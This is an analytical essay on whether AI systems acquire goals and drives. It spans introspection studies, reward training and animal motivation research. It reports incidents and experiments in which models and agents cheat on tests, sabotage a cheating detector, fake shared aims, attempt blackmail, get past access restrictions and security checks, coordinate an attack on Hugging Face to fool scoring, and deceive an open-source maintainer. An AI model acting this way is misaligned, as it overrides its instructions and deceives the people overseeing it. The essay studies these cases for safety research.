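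In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on a trace of its earlier processing.

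Pretraining doesn't seem to give a model the ability to detect injected thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent of trials without, no better than guessing. The finished version detected 10.8 per cent of injections at one setting and gave no false reports. In OLMo, a model whose developers published its successive training stages, the ability appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but not during supervised fine-tuning. Suppressing the activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised detection to 63.8 per cent and false reports to 7.3 per cent, so ordinary tests may underestimate the ability.

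It is less clear what the models are detecting. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts in two open models, which often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without editing its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models seem to detect that something is unusual, often without identifying the concept or whether it was injected.

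*Latent Introspection* (2026) partly answers this criticism. It injected a concept into models during the first turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before the second, so the transcript was the same with or without it. The models' responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. The paper's modest explanation is that the injected state persists and later processing uses it to answer.

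In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's chance of producing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gives every word a direction in the activations. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently picked soccer as its sport, swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction made it answer "Rugby".

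These directions make up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's pattern. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5 per cent. A model can therefore report on only a small part of its processing.

The base model also has these reportable states, but they favour no particular point of view. After further training, they include the assistant's reactions. When Gurnee and colleagues told the base and trained models not to think about something while copying a sentence, both represented it anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared among the trained model's states in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for the base model. This may be a sign of self-monitoring, but the instruction could have triggered the words, rather than the failure to follow it.

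### Judging and revising goals

None of these experiments let a model change its goals. The closest evidence comes from a training method that Gurnee and colleagues tried on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted ten thousand unfinished tasks, each with a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. The model wrote answers based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Gurnee and colleagues then trained it to give such answers without seeing the principles.

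The model behaved better in the tests that followed, even though nobody asked it to reflect. In one test, it played an agent that had planted a fake software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the internal states for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, which gave the model hidden instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing such states reversed only part of the improvement.

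So what a model would conclude about its conduct can affect how it acts even when it doesn't stop to reflect. But people chose the principles, and a training procedure changed the weights. The model didn't examine its own goals and decide it preferred others.

A model can also register a conflict without acting on it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin an answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in its internal states, yet it still argued for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases.

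### Why self-knowledge needs a prior goal

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. News that a bridge has closed changes the plans only of people who want to cross the river. Similarly, if a system learned that it is a language model and that engineers plan to replace it, this would not motivate it to act unless it already wanted something that replacement would affect.

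The same is true of the coffee robot, which disables its off switch if *c* < *pR*. Self-knowledge could change its estimate of *p* or lower *c* by revealing an easier method. But if the robot places no value on its task, *R* is zero, and nothing it learns about itself can give it a reason to act.

Hume's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that self-awareness can create motivation without a prior goal. It is less reassuring about language models, because they can acquire such a goal through imitation. Anyone who argues that reflection makes a predictor dangerous therefore needs to identify the prior goal and explain how self-knowledge makes it worse.

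### A character that realises what it is

Suppose a model is writing a detective story in which the detective works out that a language model is producing him. On the alarming view, he then realizes that his goals depend on a real computer and uses the model's abilities to protect that computer and gain influence outside the story.

Discovering that it is a language model would be nothing new for an AI character, since companies already train assistants to describe themselves that way. It is less obvious why the detective would care about the outside world. He wants to catch a murderer who exists only in the story, so controlling a data centre would help him only by keeping the story going. An assistant that works for a company has goals that concern real files and customers from the start, and knowing that it is an AI could help it work out what might interrupt its task. The argument therefore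 applies better to working assistants than to fictional characters.

A character's self-description may also be just a prediction. When Macar and colleagues asked Gemma to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, the AI in the scene claimed injected thoughts that weren't there. Gemma made no such false claims when it answered the same question in its role as the assistant. A character's description of its inner life is therefore poor evidence of what is happening in the network. But a predicted belief can still have real effects. If an agent issues a command to copy itself because a self-aware AI in a story would, it still creates a real copy.

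Later training may limit how far a character can take over. When Sonnet 4.5 played characters such as a demon or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high among its internal states at the start of its turn, but they never did in the base model. The trained model seems to keep track of when it is playing a part, though Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether this would stop a character from doing something harmful.

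### A system that notices a mismatch

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2025 that a language-model system able to reason about its goals may discover that they differ from the ones its developers meant to give it. For example, developers might want an agent to write software that customers find useful, but reward it in training for passing automated tests. After months of work, the agent might read its records and find that it put passing the tests ahead of what customers needed whenever the two conflicted.

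The agent could tell the developers or try to serve customers better. It could also decide that it wants to pass tests, and hide this so that nobody retrains it. Its response depends partly on what it already cares about. An agent that cares about what its developers meant will treat the mismatch as a fault, while one that cares only about passing tests has an instrumental reason to protect that goal. Reflection makes the second agent more dangerous because it didn't know it had anything to hide until it read the records.

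Knowing its situation could also help an agent hide a mismatch. Gurnee and colleagues used a test in which an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed internal states for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason it behaved well, although it still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs without that recognition.

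The same self-knowledge can help developers. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* describes work training models to confess misbehaviour and, in one case, to admit hidden objectives. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in a scoring system and conceal that it did so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its internal states even when the question was unrelated to those biases. If a model represents a mismatch in words, developers may find it before the model acts on it.

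### Conflicting tendencies that settle into one aim

An agent that learned from many authors and many tasks will probably have conflicting tendencies. Suppose it prefers speed to caution, caution to politeness, and politeness to speed. If it gives up a little time or money whenever it switches to an option it prefers, it can keep cycling through the three and lose something with each switch. An agent that noticed this would have a reason to rank them consistently.

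The agent could break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Depending on which one it reverses, it would put speed, caution or politeness first. The need for consistency doesn't determine which aim comes first, and none of these orders requires the agent to seek power.

Reflection could be dangerous if the aim that prevails then applies more widely than it did before. If an agent resolved its conflicts in favour of finishing tasks whatever the consequences, a habit that had appeared in only some kinds of work could become a constant drive. But the agent could just as well decide to defer to people, which would protect them even in situations that developers had never tested.

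Current models have only part of the unity this would require. Results from Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of its tendencies is split up by subject, though later training does seem to give the model a fairly stable assistant's viewpoint. A resolution also has to last, but the agent loses it when the conversation ends unless the agent leaves a note for later. Developers could make resolutions more permanent by training a model on its own reflections. The results with Haiku 4.5 suggest that this would affect the model's behaviour even when it wasn't reflecting.

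### Whether reflection would lead to moral goals

Some philosophers expect reflection to make a very intelligent system better. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence should be able to as well, and could then see that endlessly making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely linked to learning to respond to its other features, so a highly capable system would tend to acquire both abilities.

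In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A system could write excellent ethics papers and still want only paperclips, and it would have an instrumental reason to keep that goal. This is Hume's argument applied against the hope that reflection will make AI good.

People do sometimes change their deepest goals, but Dung suggests that an AI system's goal is better compared to basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. Even hunger strikers override their hunger rather than get rid of it. Dung also thinks that humans and AI systems may differ, because training by reward can fix an AI system's goal independently of its reasoning.

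The mathematician Olle Häggström considered a more formal argument that a superintelligence will be motivated to act morally if there are objective moral truths, if it can know them, and if sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily motivates one to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgements motivate. But many who hold the latter view think the motivation depends on being psychologically normal or rational, or that other motives can override it.

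Dung argues that even the strongest version of the view wouldn't make people safer, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, the view would imply only that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Dung's reply works well for a system that wants only paperclips, but language models don't begin with a single goal. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. That claim is too strong, because fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful while leaving it able to recognise that it is harmful. Still, if a model already has some concern for people, reflection could strengthen that concern, just as someone who values fairness may become fairer after noticing their own bias. Reflection could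 equally strengthen vanity or resentment, which are also common in human writing. Dung leaves open whether the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems restricts which goals a system can have.

### What each argument requires

The arguments that reflection makes a predictor dangerous need different conditions in addition to self-knowledge.

| | A character realises what it is | A system notices a mismatch | Tendencies settle into one aim |
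|---|---|---|---|
| Prior goal | Something it wants in the real world, not just in the story | A goal it values more than what its developers intended | A strong tendency that can apply to many situations |
| Memory | Text that keeps the same character going until the plan is complete | Records or training that reveal its pattern of behaviour | Notes or further training that carry its conclusion into later tasks |
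| Means of acting | Tools, or a reader who does what it asks | A way to hide the mismatch or prevent retraining | Tools it can use in many kinds of work |
| Accuracy of self-knowledge | A predicted belief is enough | It must be right about how its goals differ from the intended ones | It must notice that its tendencies conflict |

A base model that answers one prompt and stops has no lasting memory and no means to act on a goal. Developers already give long-running agents notes and tools, so the main uncertainty about those agents is whether they have a suitable goal before they start to reflect. A model that imitates a character can have such a goal for as long as it stays in character, and reinforcement learning might produce one that lasts longer.

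## Training by reward and persistence at tasks

Reinforcement learning can shape motivation in ways that pretraining doesn't, because it scores the results of a model's own actions. On long tasks, the attempts that score well are often those in which the model kept going after something went wrong.

### How reward strengthens persistence

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and each try has a 20 per cent chance of working. If the agent makes up to five tries, its chance of success rises to 67 per cent, because the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

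At first, the model might give up early in 900 of 1,000 practice runs and persist in the other 100. About 180 of the short runs and 67 of the persistent ones succeed, so persistent runs make up 27 per cent of the successes. If developers then train the model to imitate its successful runs, it will persist in about 27 per cent of runs in the next round, and in 56, 81 and 93 per cent in the three rounds after that.

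Many developers use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights in the direction that raises the average score. Let *π* be the chance that the model persists, *a* its success rate when it persists and *b* its success rate when it gives up early. The average score is *πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of persisting is

*π*(1 − *π*)(*a* − *b*)

This is positive whenever persistence succeeds more often, so training makes persistence more likely. It is close to zero when *π* is close to zero, so training has little effect on a behaviour that the model almost never tries.

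The score doesn't depend on why the model kept working. It might persist because it diagnoses faults carefully, imitates a stubborn programmer, or ignores warnings. Training strengthens any of these tendencies that leads to success.

A score based only on results also doesn't distinguish between kinds of obstacle. A repair may fail because of a bug, or because the agent doesn't have permission to open a folder. If the agent gets into the folder anyway and finishes the repair, the run counts as a success. Impossible tasks make the problem worse, because an honest agent scores zero on them however many times it tries. The only runs that training can strengthen are then those that fool the scoring procedure.

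Developers could also reward an agent for stopping. Suppose success earns 1 and a report that the task can't be done earns 0.3. On the repair task, five tries earn 0.67 on average, so persisting is still better. On an impossible task, honest tries earn nothing, so the agent gains by learning to tell solvable tasks from impossible ones. But if cheating goes undetected more than 30 per cent of the time, it earns more on average than the report.

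### What the system learns to pursue

There are at least four accounts of what a system learns from this kind of training. They predict different behaviour when getting a high score and doing the task require different actions. For example, developers might train an agent to repair software and score it with automatic tests, which it could pass without repairing the software.

| What training produced | If the agent can get a high score without repairing anything | If it can repair the software but nobody records a score |
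|---|---|---|
| A desire for reward | It takes the score | It has no reason to do the repair |
| A desire for task success | It repairs the software anyway | It does the repair |
| A bundle of habits, such as rerunning tests until they pass | It does whatever the situation triggers | It probably does the repair if the job looks familiar |
| Another goal that merely performs well in training | It does whatever best serves that goal | It does the repair only if that serves the goal |

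All four can lead to the same actions and scores in training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to compare them in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Mallen and Shlegeris treat a network as containing many patterns of computation, each influencing behaviour in some situations. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it.

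On this model, three kinds of motivation do especially well. A system might want reward, or something closely connected to it. It might be a schemer, which seeks reward to preserve its influence so that it can bring about some later outcome. Or it might have a mixture of motivations that score well together, though none would alone. A system that simply wants to do what the developers intended usually scores slightly worse, because it passes up points that faulty scoring would give for cheating. The disadvantage is tiny if one task in a thousand has such a fault, but large if a third of them do.

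When motivations score equally well, selection doesn't favor any of them. Which one the network ends up with then depends on the patterns it was likely to have in the first place, and for a language model those depend heavily on pretraining.

#### Whether systems come to want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that a system trained by reward need not want reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would rather get the reward without eating the pizza. His argument covers policy-gradient methods, in which reward is a number that determines how the weights change. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and those may be about pizza rather than reward.

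In a later essay on his website, Turner replies to people who think cheating by language models has proved him wrong. He says the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of making it calculate them. In reward optimisation, a system seeks the score for its own sake, for example by changing the scoring program. He thinks nearly all the known cases are specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function. By his count, the model altered it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

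That is good evidence that the model had little interest in tampering. But as Turner acknowledges, a system could also do ordinary work only for the reward, and researchers have no reliable test for that. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

He has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training would strengthen other goals first. Language models read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they could already have a tendency to seek it, which training could then strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He would consider himself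 wrong if a system chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods. This is plausible partly because a simple training method can produce a network that plans. If the network learns to predict how its work will be scored and picks actions that it expects to score well, it pursues reward even though its training method did no planning.

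Drexler makes a point similar to Turner's when he remarks that a system trained to win a game need not want to play. *The Resource Frame* adds that rewards are changes to a system's parameters, and that their sum doesn't measure how much the system values an outcome. This is a good reason not to expect an agent to look for more tasks. It is a weaker guide to how the agent behaves once someone has started the game, when wanting to win may be enough to make it ignore the rules.

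### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found that when training rewards a model for exploiting a faulty test, the effects can spread beyond that trick, so developers may need to do more than fix the test. The researchers gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to such cheating.

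After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in tests unrelated to the cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of cases. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included a plan to appear to share the developers' aims. Nobody had rewarded either behaviour. Ordinary safety training with conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in some agent tasks.

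The researchers then repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the cheating were nearly the same in both versions, so neither can fully explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a speaker who cheats resembles the dishonest characters in human writing only when the cheating is against instructions. Training by reward can therefore strengthen a whole character that the model learned by imitation.

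The researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and taught the model how to cheat, so the percentages don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary training. The comparison between the two prompts is more informative because it shows that developers can keep a reward from strengthening unwanted motives by changing what the rewarded behaviour means.

### Long-running models that don't give up

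OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the effects of greater persistence in a general model the company had built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post on the public website GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access to submit its entry, whereas earlier models had given up on that part. Other contestants used its method before OpenAI withdrew the entry.

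In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. It kept trying after a security check blocked its first attempt, and openly reported to the user that it was avoiding the check. This openness makes a hidden plan unlikely, but it also means a model can treat a restriction as an ordinary technical problem.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from these failures. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped this model stay within its limits for longer. A model that seems determined may therefore sometimes have forgotten an instruction. Forgetting doesn't explain the second case, though, because the model knew about the check. OpenAI restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole run, and reported no serious violations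 over the next several weeks.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Jain said that "there's a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

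These reports fit the repair example, in which training against giving up strengthens every way of carrying on. They don't give failure rates or identify which part of training caused the problem. The trade-off also isn't necessarily constant. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI changed, among other things, how it graded the model's behaviour in reinforcement learning.

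Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) complicate that claim. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks during the tests, so the results may not apply to the public version. They still suggest that a model can respect limits better in one set of tests and worse in another.

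### What the Hugging Face attackers were after

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows in much more detail what persistent agents pursue. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

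OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. Each agent had to use one particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret code, or "flag". An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs couldn't be exploited that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on a very persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

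Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days trying to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have received perfect scores by submitting the flags.

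Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
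| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the AI analysts tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. But the general pattern matches the messages they read themselves.

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts the agents' interest in computers and login details, since such access helps with many goals. The agents also seem to have treated it as a means to other ends. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the program in its task. When a search found no connection, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack, whereas an agent with a drive for power would have had a reason to continue.

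Passing their tasks seems to have mattered more to the agents than continuing to run. Several volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, because the results might help others pass. Most of these volunteers had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they weren't giving up much. One had a very large budget left and hesitated, then concluded that its own prospects were "already near zero". Another agent cancelled a planned experiment because it might have made its own task fail.

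It is less clear why the agents cared whether other agents passed. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents might also have been imitating human loyalty or expecting help in return. A simple desire for their own reward doesn't fit well with experiments whose results arrive after the agent's run has ended.

In other ways, the case comes closer to reward optimisation than the examples Turner had in mind. Many agents believed their tasks were impossible and still tried to get a passing score by deceiving or altering the scoring system. This doesn't meet his full test, because these agents couldn't choose between real success and a high score. Still, an agent that wanted only to complete the task would have had little reason to continue once it believed the task was impossible.

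The agents also knew they were going outside their instructions. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in. A few held back, but none tried to alert a person. One refused to take part. Another objected to emailing a real researcher because the email would be manipulative, and the agent that had proposed it then dropped the idea.

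### A faulty test, a literal reading or a drive

The impossible tasks in ExploitGym suggest that bad test design could explain much of this behaviour. A separate incident allows a partial check of that explanation. In July 2026, AISI ran a simulated cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

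In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this one sustained effort, so they are weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is than 19 independent cases would be.

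AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. The mistake made the behaviour more likely in those runs, but it wasn't necessary, because other agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

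In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish exactly as someone worded it, with results the person never wanted. The comparison suits the AISI case fairly well, because nobody had told the agents not to contact strangers or deceive them. It suits the Hugging Face case less well, because those agents had explicit instructions to use only the specified weakness and broke them to get a pass. The contest entry differs from both, because the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that OpenAI hadn't given it.

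A reader of a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the Hugging Face investigators suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was "trying very hard to complete the task". If so, communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were just useful ways to succeed. This explains most of the evidence if "complete" can mean getting a pass without doing the work.

Whether such effort amounts to a drive depends on how many kinds of work it appears in. Models from two companies have persisted past limits in software research, cybersecurity tests and everyday internal work, so a general drive to finish tasks is a serious possibility. It would differ from an animal's drives because each goal came from an assigned task, and there is no sign that the agents looked for new tasks. In the AISI tests, no agent tried to break out of the isolated environment or attack the institute's own systems,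 although many had difficult tasks. Threatening a model with shutdown or replacement tests self-preservation more directly.

It is also uncertain how much of this tendency comes from reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face investigation didn't cover training, and METR has called for inquiries into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same long tasks, rewarding one only for results and the other also for honestly reporting when a task can't be done within the rules. If both then received impossible tasks and only the first tried to cheat, the difference would come from the reward.

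## How intense such motivation would be, and when intensity is dangerous

An agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle has some motivation to finish, but persistence alone doesn't show what it would sacrifice to do so. Psychologists have faced the same problem with animals for about a century. They usually make something the animal wants harder to get, then measure how much it will put up with to get it.

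### What an animal will pay

Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, reported a long series of such experiments at Columbia University. A rat could reach food, water or some other attraction only by crossing a grid that gave it an electric shock. After each crossing, the experimenter let it have a nibble or a lick and put it back at the start. The number of crossings in 20 minutes measured the strength of the drive. These were the highest averages for rats of standard age:

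| What was on the other side | Condition of the rats | Average crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Their litter | Mothers, about 15 hours after giving birth | 22.4 |
| Water | One day without water | 20.4 |
| Food | Three days without food | 18.2 |
| A rat of the opposite sex | Males a day after mating, females in heat | 13.8 |
| A new space to explore | Not deprived of food or water | 6.0 |

Individual rats varied a lot, so the order of the first three drives is uncertain. The effect of deprivation is much clearer. Rats with a constant supply of food or water crossed about 16 fewer times than deprived rats.

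Longer deprivation didn't always lead to more crossings. Rats crossed about 13 fewer times after six days without water than after one day. They surely needed water more by then, but they were probably too weak to keep crossing. A measure like this therefore depends on both how much an animal wants something and how much it is able to do.

Progressive-ratio experiments increase the work required for a reward during the test. *Long-Term Effects of Chronic Intermittent Ethanol Exposure in Adolescent and Adult Rats* describes a version in which a rat had to press a lever 5 times for its first food pellet, 8 times for the second and 11 for the third. The fifteenth pellet required 345 presses, and a rat that earned all fifteen had pressed the lever 1,458 times. An animal's breakpoint is the most effort it makes before it gives up. Researchers can change the breakpoint without changing the food.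 *Role of laterodorsal tegmentum projections to nucleus accumbens in reward-related behaviors* reports an experiment in which pellets from one lever came with stimulation of a brain pathway, and the animals worked much harder on that lever than on the other.

Requiring effort can also show that a preference is weak. In experiments that B. A. Baldwin published in 1979, pigs with a simple light switch preferred light, keeping it on 72 per cent of the time. When they had to hold their snouts in a beam to keep the lights on, they did so only 0.5 per cent of the time.

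### Wanting without liking

Rats' motivation to eat can change while their signs of pleasure in food stay the same. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge believed that animals work hard for food because it gives them pleasure, until his own experiments contradicted this. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. These rats no longer tried to eat, but when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, they still made the facial movements that rats and human babies make in response to pleasant tastes. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat eagerly without showing any more pleasure.

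Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking". Later studies found a similar separation in people. People given drugs that block dopamine reported less desire for more food or cocaine but rated the pleasure as highly as before. Addiction fits this pattern too. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if dopamine caused pleasure, people whose dopamine systems had become more sensitive would need less of a drug to enjoy it as much, which nobody thinks happens in addiction.

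Wanting may separate from pleasure less often in ordinary life than these cases suggest. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding a thing is, and that many of the exceptions involve artificial interference with dopamine. The exceptions still show that strong motivation doesn't require strong pleasure, so even if we were sure that AI systems feel nothing, we would still have to find out how hard they will work for a goal.

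### Why the idea is slippery for an ideal agent

Economists and computer scientists often describe an agent's preferences with utilities, which are numbers that rank its options. An ideal agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose it assigns a utility of 3 to finishing a job and 2 to stopping when told to. Multiplying every utility by ten would change these to 30 and 20, but the agent would make the same choices, so its preferences wouldn't be ten times as intense in any sense that affects its behaviour.

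The ideal agent also acts on even the smallest advantage. If finishing is worth 2.000001 and stopping is worth 2, it finishes every time. Its behavior looks as determined as that of an agent for which the difference is 1,000.

Real animals and machines are less consistent. Researchers often describe their choices with the softmax rule, in which the probability of choosing option *i* is

*P*(*i*) = e^(*βu*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*βu*ⱼ)

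Here *u*ᵢ is the utility of option *i*, and *β* sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. If two options have utilities of 1.0 and 0.9, an agent with *β* = 1 picks the better one 52.5 per cent of the time. With *β* = 50, it does so 99.3 per cent of the time.

An observer can't work out *β* from the second split. Options worth 50 and 45 with *β* = 1 give the same percentages as options worth 1.0 and 0.9 with *β* = 50. The agent's choices depend only on *β* multiplied by utility, so the observer can't tell a slight preference that the agent follows carefully from a strong one that it follows carelessly.

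An observer can measure how much of one thing an agent will give up for another. If an agent is equally likely to choose a finished report or 40 minutes of extra computing time, it values them equally, whatever *β* is. Warden's grid likewise measures a rat's thirst relative to its aversion to the shock, not on an absolute scale.

Berridge argues that hunger mainly raises the value of food. This is why hunger changes behaviour, whereas multiplying every utility by the same amount doesn't. An animal that values a meal at 2 and staying safely in its burrow at 5 will stay in. If hunger triples the value of the meal to 6 but doesn't change the value of safety, the animal will go out. The corresponding danger for an AI system is a process that raises the weight of one goal, such as finishing the task, without raising the weight of the others.

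A high *β* makes an agent act more reliably on its preferences, so the danger depends on what the agent prefers. Suppose an agent values obeying a shutdown order at 1.0 and evading it at 0.9. With *β* = 1, it evades nearly half of all such orders, although it prefers to obey. With *β* = 50, it evades about 7 in 1,000. If the agent preferred to evade, the same increase in *β* would make it evade more often.

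### Satiable and unlimited goals

Thirst ends when an animal has drunk enough. A simple model treats a drive as the square of a deficit. An animal that is 10 units short of water has a drive of 100. Drinking one unit lowers the drive to 81, so that unit is worth 19. When the deficit is *d*, the next unit is worth *d*² − (*d* − 1)², or 2*d* − 1. The table compares this with a linear goal that values every unit at 2.

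| Deficit | Value of one more unit to the drive | Value of one more unit to the linear goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 |

At a deficit of 10, the drive is much stronger than the linear goal. But filling the whole deficit is worth only 100, and another unit after that has negative value. The linear goal gains 2 per unit, so it is worth 100 after 50 units and 2 million after a million.

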